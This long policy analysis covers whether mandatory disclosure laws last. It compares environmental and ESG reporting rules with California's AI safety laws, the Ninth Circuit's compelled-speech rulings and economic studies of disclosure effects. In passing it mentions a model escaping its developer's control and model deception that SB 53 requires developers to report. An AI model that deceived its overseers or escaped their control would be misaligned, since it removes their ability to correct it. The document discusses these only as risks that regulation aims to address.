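Nutrition labels have both organised users and disclosers who gain from them. Consumer and health groups wanted the labels, and some food manufacturers came to support a federal label because it spared them from meeting several state standards and helped them sell healthier products. Campaign finance reports have organised users but hardly any politicians who gain from disclosing, so the rules get stricter after scandals and weaker between them. Trade unions' financial reports had neither. Until 2000, union members had to visit a government reading room or order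 copies by post, and a typical report ran to well over a hundred pages. Few members asked for anything better, and the system languished for four decades. When the Bush administration expanded it in 2003, the support came from businesses without unions.

Companies rarely support disclosure until they have adapted to a working system or consider one inevitable. Some then want their competitors to face the same duty. For example, firms that had led in preventing pollution pushed to extend the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) to exempt industries.

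The theory explains improvement better than survival, and it leaves cause and effect uncertain. Community groups came to use mortgage lending reports to fight discrimination by banks, and then defended the reports. So organised users can be both a cause and a result of a law's survival, and a new law may have few of them simply because it is new.

### Why some reforms stick

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) covers reforms that serve the general public at the expense of organised interests. His opening example is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed dozens of tax breaks to pay for lower rates. Both parties celebrated the act, but over the next 20 years they added new tax breaks, and the coalition behind it broke up.

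Patashnik thinks the most resilient reforms break up old alliances and create new interests that depend on the reform, whereas other researchers had argued that a law's durability depends on whether the coalition that passed it stays in power. After airline deregulation, for example, airlines rebuilt their route networks around it and new competitors entered the market, so returning to the old system would have meant undoing billions of dollars of investment. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) also uses airline deregulation as an example of a reform that lasted.

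Disclosure laws rarely create anything so hard to reverse. A company that has built a system to count its emissions loses little if the duty ends, because it can switch the system off and save the running costs. The accounting firms that audit internal controls have more to lose, since part of their fees comes from audits the law requires. Illinois's yearly AI audits could create a profession with a similar financial interest from 2028. California's law so far gives few businesses a financial reason to defend it.

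AI safety reporting has a problem that Patashnik described in the Niskanen Center interview. Drawing on his work with Kent Weaver, he said that diffuse benefits combined with concentrated short-term losses are a warning sign. He added that it is hard to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, however much good they do.

In Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), Patashnik also reviewed research by the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who studied 111 notable repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. They found that a significant law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after passage and then drops sharply. Laws that one party passes alone are more likely to be repealed, whatever the total number of votes. If state laws follow the same pattern, SB 53's risk of repeal will rise until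 about 2035. An agency can still remove much of a law's content after the risk of repeal has dropped. The TRI was 20 years old when the EPA weakened it.

### Mary Graham on AI

In *Disclosure Dilemmas* (August 2023), Mary Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, applied this history to AI shortly after seven leading companies had promised President Biden more openness about their safety testing. She argues that transparency can reduce public risks but may take years or decades to do so. Companies can shape the rules to favour themselves, publish information nobody can use, or fail to change even when customers respond. Success depends on whether the information becomes broader, more accurate and more widely used over time.

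Graham's model is corporate financial reporting. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 left out railroads and banks and did not standardise the reports. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Investors came to rely on the reports, accountants and rating agencies gained a stake in them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. Graham wants AI regulators to plan for the same process by monitoring whether disclosure works, updating the rules often and punishing evasion.

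Parts of the new state laws fit this advice, such as California's yearly review of its definitions and New York's rule-making office. The comparison with company accounts is weaker, because investors needed those accounts to decide what to buy, whereas few people choose a chatbot by reading its developer's assessment of biological weapons risks. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern, finding that existing transparency policies for training data often fall short of their aims. Officials, researchers and journalists will probably have to be the main users of frontier safety reports. Regulators and Congress likewise used the TRI's data far more than home buyers or investors did.

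### Seven laws compared

The two books suggest asking whether some reporting companies gain from a disclosure law, whether the people who use the disclosures are organised, and whether companies have already adapted to the law. The histories of the seven laws suggest also asking whether a legislature itself ordered the reports. Neither book rates the seven laws this way, so the ratings here are judgements.

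| Law | Do some reporting companies gain? | Organised users? | Companies already reporting? | Did a legislature order it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Some | Partly; mainly officials | Yes | Yes | Weakened 2006, restored 2009 |
| Internal-control audits | Few, though auditors do | Yes; investors | Large companies only | Yes | Kept for large companies, lifted for small ones |
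| Oil and mining payments | Few | Yes; anti-corruption groups | Not in the US | Yes | Struck down, disapproved, reissued in weaker form |
| EPA greenhouse gas programme | Some | Partly; mainly officials | Yes | In lasting form, only for oil and gas | Repeal proposed for 46 of 47 categories |
| EU sustainability directives | Few | Yes; investors and campaigners | A minority | Yes | Cut by the legislature |
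| SEC climate rule | Few | Yes, but under political attack | No | No | Suspended; rescission proposed |
| SB 53 | Some | Few so far | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, in one state | In force |

The clearest difference between the American disclosure rules that lasted or came back and those that didn't is whether a legislature required them. Legislative requirements brought back the TRI's detailed reports and the payments rule, and they explain why the EPA treated oil and gas differently from other industries in the same proposal. Legislators can still weaken such laws, as the EU's cuts show. SB 53 is therefore fairly safe from California's agencies, but Congress could override it.

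Organised users helped with one of the recoveries, though they did not prevent the cuts. Without Oxfam's lawsuit, the SEC might have left the payments rule unwritten for much longer. SB 53 is weak on organised users, which suggests it could be harder to restore than some of these older laws if it were cut.

Seven cases can't support much more than that, because four conditions with at least three possible ratings each allow at least 81 combinations, and many theories would fit the seven we have. One rival theory is that only climate reporting is in trouble. Climate was central to the SEC's rule, the EPA programme and much of what the EU cut, while the three laws that lasted or came back concern toxic chemicals, accounting and corruption. If that theory is right, the ESG rollbacks are of little use for predicting what will happen to mandatory AI safety reporting.

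The comparison cases are also a biased sample. They are well documented because someone attacked them, and comebacks are memorable. The sample omits laws that nobody attacked and proposals that opponents stopped before adoption, such as the national reporting of hospital errors that the Institute of Medicine called for in 1999. Knowing what happened to a law also makes it hard to rate its support fairly.

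We don't really know how these cases will end, because their apparent outcomes have changed before. As of 2008, an agency had successfully weakened the TRI. In 2017 the payments rule looked permanently defeated, and in 2024 the greenhouse gas programme looked secure.

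## Court rulings on which disclosures a state may compel

Some older disclosure laws survived hostile agencies because a legislature had ordered the reports, but a legislature's order does not protect a reporting requirement that a court finds unconstitutional. California's legislature passed both of the state's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* that all of SB 261 and part of SB 253 probably violate the First Amendment.

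Frontier AI laws cover very few companies, which helps them politically but not in court, where one company can object to compelled speech as easily as 2,000 can. The outcome of such a challenge depends mostly on what the law makes a company say.

### The three tests

US courts judge laws that compel companies to speak by one of three tests. The easiest for governments to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under this test, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

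The middle test, intermediate scrutiny, comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities. It applies to commercial speech, roughly speech that proposes a transaction or concerns the speaker's economic interests. The government must have a substantial interest and show that the law directly advances it without burdening much more speech than necessary. Either side can win under this test, so the evidence matters a lot.

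Most other laws that single out speech by its content face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve it. Governments rarely meet this test. *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026), decided eleven days before *Sanchez*, concerned a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skip meetings at which the employer gives its opinion on politics or religion. The law restricts speech rather than compels it, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and kept the law blocked because it applies only when an employer discusses those two topics.

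If a state makes electricity suppliers print the price per kilowatt-hour on each bill, *Zauderer* should apply. If it makes them report how much carbon dioxide their own plants emit, a court might choose intermediate scrutiny. If it makes them explain how climate policy ought to change their business, the suppliers can argue for strict scrutiny, and they will probably win if the court applies it.

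Judges disagree about when a fact is "uncontroversial". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops tell customers about mobile phones' radio-frequency exposure, reasoning that a true statement does not become controversial just because people argue about the subject. The D.C. Circuit has been more suspicious of facts that carry a moral message.

### Earlier rulings on disclosure

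The D.C. court's best-known case on this point is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to investigate whether the metal had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that could not rule this out had to say that its products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The court struck down this last requirement in 2014, and confirmed its decision a year later, because it made companies tell customers that their goods were "ethically tainted". Companies still had to investigate and file a report of the facts, but they no longer had to use the label.

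In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion on religious grounds, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services including abortion. The court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice, because it concerned services the centres did not provide and because abortion is a controversial topic.

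The Ninth Circuit has since applied *NIFLA* to an ordinary consumer warning. California wanted to require a cancer warning under Proposition 65 on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate, although regulators and scientists disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the state had less burdensome ways to convey its message. Judge Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority had relied on an opinion about abortion when the Supreme Court had given no guidance on compelled commercial speech in consumer protection. The case poses a problem for AI laws because experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

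Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are closer still. California's AB 587 required large social media platforms to report whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they enforced those terms. The law did not require any particular policy, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* the court still applied strict scrutiny and blocked these reporting requirements. It reasoned that describing a moderation policy in the state's categories implicitly takes a position on how platforms should treat controversial content. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirements.

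*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports would go to the state and remain confidential. The court disagreed because the law still compelled businesses to form and write down an opinion about risks to children. It found the requirement likely unconstitutional.

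### What SB 253 and SB 261 require

SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026, and were to add Scope 3 from 2027. SB 261 has a lower threshold of $500 million and requires companies to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. These risks could be physical, such as a wildfire that destroys a warehouse, or could come from the transition to cleaner energy, such as a new carbon tax. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

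Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, arguing that the two laws violated the First Amendment, that federal clean air law displaced them, and that they interfered with trade between states. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused to block either law, finding that both regulated commercial speech. The appeal concerned only the First Amendment claim.

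The Chamber's *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that neither law regulates commercial speech. It also argued that SB 253 could not be upheld under *Zauderer* because the emissions reports have nothing to do with a product on offer and are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the state had no evidence that companies were deceiving anyone. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* argued that SB 261 does not force companies to give opinions and passes both of the easier tests.

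The challengers asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction on 10 November 2025. Iowa and 24 other states supported them and accused California of trying to be a "national regulator" of greenhouse gases, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal, and the challengers withdrew their application. The first SB 261 reports had been due on 1 January 2026.

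The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal that January. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), the discussion was less about climate policy than about how to separate standardised facts from the narrative judgements that SB 261 can require. The court's decision, ten months later, separated them in much the same way.

### Why Scope 1 and 2 reporting stands

Two of the three judges voted to let California require Scope 1 and 2 reports. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the majority opinion, treated the reports as commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations and matter to those who provide its capital. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). She noted that a company does not have to accept blame for its emissions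 or endorse California's climate policy, which distinguishes the reports from the conflict minerals label.

The court applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test would have been enough. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court accepted two of the state's three reasons for the law: giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. It rejected the third reason, preventing misleading claims, because California had not shown that companies routinely mislead people when they discuss climate change.

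One of the SEC's arguments against its own climate rule was that disclosure changes how companies behave. In *Sanchez* the same effect helped California, because a state may try to change that behaviour. Supporters of a state AI law therefore have good reason to collect evidence that reporting makes developers more careful.

### Why Scope 3 and climate-risk reports probably fail

The court treated Scope 3 reporting as outside commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, because these emissions come from "diffuse third-party conduct" and not from the company's own operations. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court considered neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. It also found the connection between Scope 3 emissions and investment decisions too remote. California had no studies showing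 that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The challengers argued that California could estimate companies' emissions itself instead of making them report. The court's response depended on the level of scrutiny it applied. It rejected the argument for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which it reviewed under intermediate scrutiny. For Scope 3, which it reviewed under strict scrutiny, it counted the state's own estimates among the less burdensome alternatives that California should have used.

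The court's boundary is also less clear than its reasoning suggests. Scope 2 emissions come from power stations that usually belong to someone else, and companies often calculate them from the average mix of the local grid. Volvo Group's two Scope 2 figures, calculated by different methods, differ by a factor of almost three. The court still treated emissions from the electricity a company buys as part of the company's own operations, while treating emissions from the steel it buys as other people's conduct. As a result, a truck maker's report to California can now leave out almost all of its emissions.

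All three judges agreed that SB 261 is probably unconstitutional. The law requires companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to assess how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw this as compelling "value-laden" judgements on a "politically fraught" subject, as quoted in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary reports or, to reduce emissions, regulate them directly.

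The court gave more weight to whether a disclosure contains facts or judgements than to whether it concerns financial risk. SB 261 lost even though it covered risks to the company's own finances, while the Scope 1 and 2 reports survived even though they also describe the company's effects on the climate. This is surprising if one expects financial materiality to be the safer basis for a disclosure law. It is harder for a state to compel a careful judgement than an emissions figure, though investors may find the judgement more useful.

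Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the result on Scope 3 and SB 261 but dissented on Scope 1 and 2, and would have blocked both laws. The ruling in favor of Scope 1 and 2 disclosure therefore depended on one vote. Presidents of both parties had appointed the three judges, so their agreement on SB 261 suggests that its weakness was not just partisan.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

The Ninth Circuit decided only who was likely to win. The case now goes back to Judge Wright, who must follow the Ninth Circuit's view of the law but can reach a different conclusion after seeing more evidence. The Chamber has said it will ask for permanent injunctions.

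Judge Wright must first decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. In California, this depends on whether the remaining text makes sense on its own and whether the legislature would have passed it anyway. Scope 3 has its own definition and a later start date, so it should be easy to separate from the text. It is harder to determine whether legislators would have wanted the law without it. If Judge Wright decides that they would not, Scope 1 and 2 reporting could also end, even though it passed the constitutional test.

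Either side could ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal, and WilmerHale puts the deadline at about 23 November. The Dispute Index's account, updated that day, listed no such request. The losing side can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Morrison Foerster says California's legislature could also pass a revised law in 2027.

When the court blocked SB 261 and Scope 3 reporting, no company had yet had to file under either requirement. This resembles the pattern in the EU and in American audit law, where lawmakers exempted companies that had not yet begun to comply. Timing explains less of the court's decision, because companies naturally sue before a deadline and because the court allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting, which was just as new. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling.

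### xAI and the training data law

A case about AI has reached the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued at the end of 2025, days before the law took effect, arguing that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. xAI had already merged with X Corp., which had won the case over social media reports a year earlier.

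In March 2026, a federal district judge refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013. He found that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret the law would make it reveal. He also considered the law a request for facts about datasets rather than for the company's opinion of them. xAI appealed. In July, Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that California had defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, which is the language of intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in November.

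Under the reasoning in *Sanchez*, California has the better case. A training data summary describes what a developer has already done to make its own product. The content often comes from other people, but the developer knows what it collected and doesn't have to estimate it, as a company does with Scope 3 emissions. xAI's best argument is probably that customers have little use for such a summary. The court accepted emissions figures partly because investors use them, and California may find it harder to show that customers use a list of data sources to choose a chatbot.

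A win for California would not settle whether SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, is constitutional, because SB 53 requires predictions and AB 2013 requires hardly any. But if California lost because the First Amendment protects a developer from having to describe its own training data, few of SB 53's publication duties would be safe.

### Which parts of SB 53 could survive

*Sanchez* did not concern AI, so applying it to SB 53 is an inference, and a court might see the duties differently. A state's disclosure requirement is more likely to survive a court challenge if it covers what a company did and measured than if it covers what might happen.

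| Duty under SB 53 | Closest precedent | Likely strength in court |
|---|---|---|
| State a model's intended uses and supported languages | *Zauderer* | Strong |
| Publish test results and the role of outside evaluators | Scope 1 and 2 | Fairly strong |
| Report incidents to the state | Scope 1 and 2 | Fairly strong |
| Publish a safety framework | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Uncertain |
| Publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 261 | Weaker |
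| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Weaker |

One system card could contain both measurements and predictions. For example, a developer might ask 80 volunteers without scientific training to plan a laboratory procedure, with half of them using a new model. If 12 of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with 5 of the 40 without it, the developer can report those numbers as it would report tonnes of carbon dioxide. But if it must also say how likely the model is to contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people, it has to predict what criminals will do, how the police will respond and what materials will be available.

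That prediction has two weaknesses. It concerns an uncertain future, like the disclosures SB 261 requires, and the harm would come partly from what other people do with the product, as with Scope 3 emissions. The third-party objection is weaker for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because no malicious customer is involved. But experts disagree about that risk even more than about the risk of biological weapons, so a challenger could call it speculative.

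Incident reports are mostly factual, but one of SB 53's four categories requires a judgement. A developer has to report certain kinds of deception by a model only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. A duty to report any deception that got past the developer's controls would be easier to defend, but it would produce many more reports.

### The developer's own words and its own product

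California could argue that SB 53 does not dictate a developer's views, because the developer writes its own framework, chooses its own danger levels and can explain why it considers a risk small. In this respect, SB 53 does differ from a compulsory warning with fixed wording. But *X Corp.* weakens this argument, because the social media platforms also chose their own policies and only had to describe them. According to the committee analysis of SB 53, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which is close to what AB 587 required of platforms on hate speech.

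California has a stronger argument based on SB 53's subject matter. AB 587 dealt with which lawful opinions a platform should allow, which is central to the First Amendment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe what it does to prevent its product from helping someone make a nerve agent. Hardly anyone thinks a product should give that help, so describing the precautions does not commit the developer to one side of a political dispute. This could change if AI safety became a partisan cause. The court objected to SB 261 partly because climate policy is politically contested, so a campaign against AI safety laws could weaken them in court as well as in the legislature.

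SB 53 also concerns the developer's own product. The developer holds the model and runs the tests, so it does not need to send questionnaires to thousands of suppliers, and much of the criticism of Scope 3 does not apply. California would also have trouble producing the information itself. It could estimate a factory's emissions from the fuel the factory burns, but it has no comparable way to estimate the capabilities of an unreleased model, because it has no access to the model.

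Incident reports and summaries of internal use go only to the government, so the developer doesn't have to say anything to the public. After *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to accept this as a complete defence. Confidentiality could still reduce the burden, and a developer would find it hard to argue that a confidential incident report damages its reputation. The facts are also simpler than in *NetChoice*, because a developer that loses control of a model usually has a specific event to describe, whereas NetChoice's members had to judge which content might harm children.

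Another reply is that many established laws require companies to discuss the future. A company that sells shares, for example, must describe its main risks, including some that may never materialise. But courts have long treated securities regulation as a special case, and SB 53 also applies to developers that have never sold shares to the public. California would do better to argue that buyers need safety information about AI, just as they do about medicines.

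### Other ways to achieve the same aim

If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, the dispute would be over less restrictive alternatives, since nobody would contest that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. In *Sanchez*, the court mentioned voluntary disclosure and direct regulation of emissions as alternatives. A challenger to SB 53 could likewise argue that developers published safety policies before the law existed. California would answer that developers can drop voluntary policies when competition increases, which is the reason Anthropic gave for supporting the law.

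The state could also regulate directly. A law that bans the release of a dangerous model restricts less speech than a law that makes the developer publish a report, but it restricts the business far more. California chose transparency in SB 53 after its governor had vetoed a more demanding bill. A court that struck down the reports as too burdensome would push the state back towards inspections, required tests or licences. Developers that want light regulation therefore have a reason to hesitate before bringing a First Amendment case.

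Developers would not all have to agree to sue, though. xAI sued over AB 2013 while other developers complied. A developer may not even need to sue in its own name, because a trade association can sue for its members. In the case about workplace meetings, Tallman found it enough that one of the three industry groups had members that held such meetings and faced a credible threat of enforcement. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore does little to protect the law from a lawsuit.

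California would also need evidence. The majority in *Sanchez* could rely on studies of emissions, but no one can count the catastrophes that safety reports have prevented. Judges applying intermediate scrutiny sometimes accept history and common sense instead of statistics, and California could show smaller effects, such as a developer fixing a fault because it had to report it. Such evidence might not be enough under strict scrutiny.

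### What would happen if part of the law fell

A court could block the public risk summaries but leave the requirements for test results and incident reports in place. Readers would then have to interpret the tests themselves, which experts could do fairly well. The loss would be greater if the court also blocked the safety framework requirement, because SB 53 makes a developer follow what it has published. A developer that did not have to publish a framework could avoid making any promise the Attorney General could enforce. A compelled-speech challenge would not affect the protection for employees who report dangers, because that protection does not require the company to say anything.

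The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk raises a different problem because it restricts speech, and only on certain subjects. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so California can punish a developer that lies about a model's test results to win customers. A chief executive's remark in a debate about whether AI threatens humanity is less clearly commercial, and a court could apply strict scrutiny to a ban on such remarks, as it did to the law on workplace meetings. The exception for good-faith statements would help California, but a court might still limit the ban to statements made in the course of business.

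A legislature that wants to reduce these risks could ask for more facts and fewer judgements. Standard questions about how long a developer tested a model and who had access would make reports comparable and would be easier to defend under *Sanchez* than an open request to assess catastrophic risk. SB 53 prescribes little and lets developers explain themselves in their own words, and those explanations are the part most similar to SB 261.

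If a state compels only facts, a developer could publish 40 accurate test scores without saying whether it believes the model is safe. For rare disasters, that judgement is often what the public most wants to know. A state could require an overall safety assessment but reduce the legal risk by letting a developer decline to give one if it explains which evidence is missing, though a court might object to the compulsory explanation too.

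### Other courts and Europe

*Sanchez* binds federal district courts only in the Ninth Circuit. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, whose judges can read the First Amendment differently. If a court in California blocked that state's safety framework requirement, New York's version could still apply from January 2027, and a developer that operates nationwide would have to publish much the same document. Climate disclosure had no such backup when the SEC abandoned its rule, because California was the first state to require these reports. But the three AI laws share so much wording that a single loss in the Supreme Court could affect all of them.

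The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but European judges usually give legislators more room to require information than American judges do under the First Amendment. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that health warnings must cover 65% of the front and back of a cigarette packet. A developer could argue under EU law that a particular duty is disproportionate, but would have a much harder time persuading a court that having to write a risk assessment is forced speech.

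If an American court ruled against SB 53, the developers it covers would still write frameworks and model reports for the European AI Office, but the public would see less of those documents.

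## Measured effects and costs of mandatory disclosure

When the Ninth Circuit let California require Scope 1 and 2 reports, it relied partly on studies that found emissions falling by 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. Economists have also estimated the effects of mandatory reporting on mine injuries, river pollution and spending on corporate social responsibility (CSR). Most of these studies find that companies improve somewhat on whatever they have to report. None of them covers AI, and the usual method would be hard to apply to an industry of about a dozen companies.

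### How to estimate the effect of a reporting law

If emissions fall after a reporting law takes effect, the cause could be the law, a recession or cheaper gas. Comparing companies that report with companies that don't is no better, because the two groups probably differed from the start. Economists therefore usually compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

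Suppose a law makes a group of factories report their emissions, and their average emissions fall from 100,000 tonnes a year to 88,000. Over the same years, average emissions at similar factories in a neighbouring country with no such law fall 5%, from 80,000 tonnes to 76,000. If the reporting factories had followed the same trend, they would have averaged 95,000 tonnes. The law's estimated effect is the difference between 95,000 and 88,000 tonnes, a reduction of 7.4%.

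Researchers generally work with many firms and years, and estimate an equation such as:

ln(emissions) = firm effect + year effect + β · (must report × after the law) + other factors + error

The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect all firms. The logarithm makes changes proportional, so the law's proportional effect is e^β − 1. In the example, β is ln(0.88) − ln(0.95), or about −0.077.

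The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can check whether they did so before it took effect, but this can't rule out some other change that affected only one group at the same time as the law.

### Greenhouse gases in Britain and North America

In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. Its Scope 1 data came from the EU's carbon market, where outside verifiers check each site's figures. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others.

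This is surprising because anyone could already look up each site's emissions, and more than two thirds of the British companies had given data to a voluntary disclosure project. The law mainly required them to add up the figures and print the total where shareholders would see it.

The main weakness is that every company under the new duty was British, so anything else that affected British industry after 2013 could have produced the same result. Downar and colleagues removed power producers from the sample because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge for them in the same year. The size of the effect also depends on choices in the analysis. In a 2020 working paper, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues had estimated it at 14% to 18%.

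Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which published mostly information that had not been public before. He compared American industrial sites between 2010 and 2013 with Canadian ones, which had already been reporting their emissions for years. American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones after the EPA published the first data in January 2012. The reductions were concentrated in industries that can't easily move production abroad, such as cement, so companies were probably not just shifting emissions to other countries.

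Managers seem to have used the data to compare their sites with competitors'. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Sites that had emitted more than similar ones later cut more, and the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20% to 31%. The effect was also larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests that companies were worried about future laws.

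AI developers could learn from each other in the same way, since their safety staff can read competitors' system cards. American sites began measuring their emissions in 2010 and sent the first figures to the EPA in 2011, before the figures were published. Tomar found no significant reduction in this period, although he had to estimate what the sites had emitted before 2010. This finding is less encouraging for the state AI laws, under which incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk also go only to officials. The comparison isn't exact, because the EPA was collecting data for possible future rules, while an attorney general who learns of a broken safety commitment can sue.

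### Mines and rivers

After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published the same records on its website. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines belonging to the 151 owners subject to the requirement with other American mines. At the mines of those 151 owners, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines.

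Investors seem to have been one source of pressure. A mine owner that receives an imminent-danger order must report it to the SEC within four business days, and share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when owners made these reports. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. This supports the idea that disclosure works through investors, although they may also have reacted because a dangerous mine can be expensive for its owner.

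For fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock, the pressure came from local people. From about 2010, many American states began to require companies to disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals it used. In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with readings from water monitoring stations between 2006 and 2019. They looked for four salts typical of fracking wastewater and compared river basins with fracking to nearby ones without it.

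Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect, though the drop for one of the four salts was generally not statistically significant. Other kinds of water pollution did not fall in the same way, nor did salts in areas with only conventional drilling. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement came from more careful work, including fewer wastewater spills.

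Bonetti and colleagues also found more local news coverage, more protests and more volunteers at anti-fracking groups after the rules began. Water quality improved most in places with a local newspaper or environmental group. This is some of the best evidence for disclosure, partly because the estimate depends on readings that the companies did not produce. It also suggests that a report does little if nobody uses it, which matters for SB 53 because its reports have few organised users so far.

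### Broader CSR reports

Those four mandates each concerned one or two things that someone could count. The results for general CSR reports are harder to interpret.

China began to require CSR reports from companies in two stock exchange indices in 2008. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) found in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* that these companies became less profitable than companies that did not have to report. In the cities with the highest share of reporting companies, industrial wastewater fell by 28% and sulphur dioxide by 24% between 2006 and 2011, according to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019). These figures may include reductions that would have happened anyway, so they are not comparable with the 8% for British companies. Private companies accounted for most of the reduction in pollution, although most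 of the lost profit was at state-owned ones.

A company that has to report on one problem may neglect another. China required some companies to report what they did to reduce poverty, in addition to their general ESG reports. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, by Jiang, Kang and colleagues, found that these companies spent more on fighting poverty but also polluted more, especially if they were short of money. An AI developer with a limited safety budget might similarly move staff from work on more ordinary harms to work on the catastrophic risks in its public framework.

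The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014, later replaced by the CSRD, required large listed companies to report on social and environmental matters from the 2017 financial year. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies increased their CSR activities even before the directive applied. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously done and reported little.

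A more recent study, Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* (accepted by a journal in December 2025), compared European and American companies' greenhouse gas emissions, water use and waste. Environmental performance improved overall, but the study found no effect in energy, materials or utilities, the most polluting sectors. Ernst also found signs that the directive influenced companies outside Europe. If these included the American companies in the comparison group, the study could understate the directive's effect.

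Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) cite 2025 research that found investors moved money into lower-carbon assets under mandatory climate reporting. They doubt that the result applies directly to the EU. Selling an oil company's shares to another investor also doesn't reduce emissions unless the company reacts.

| Study | Measured change | Source of the outcome data | Likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
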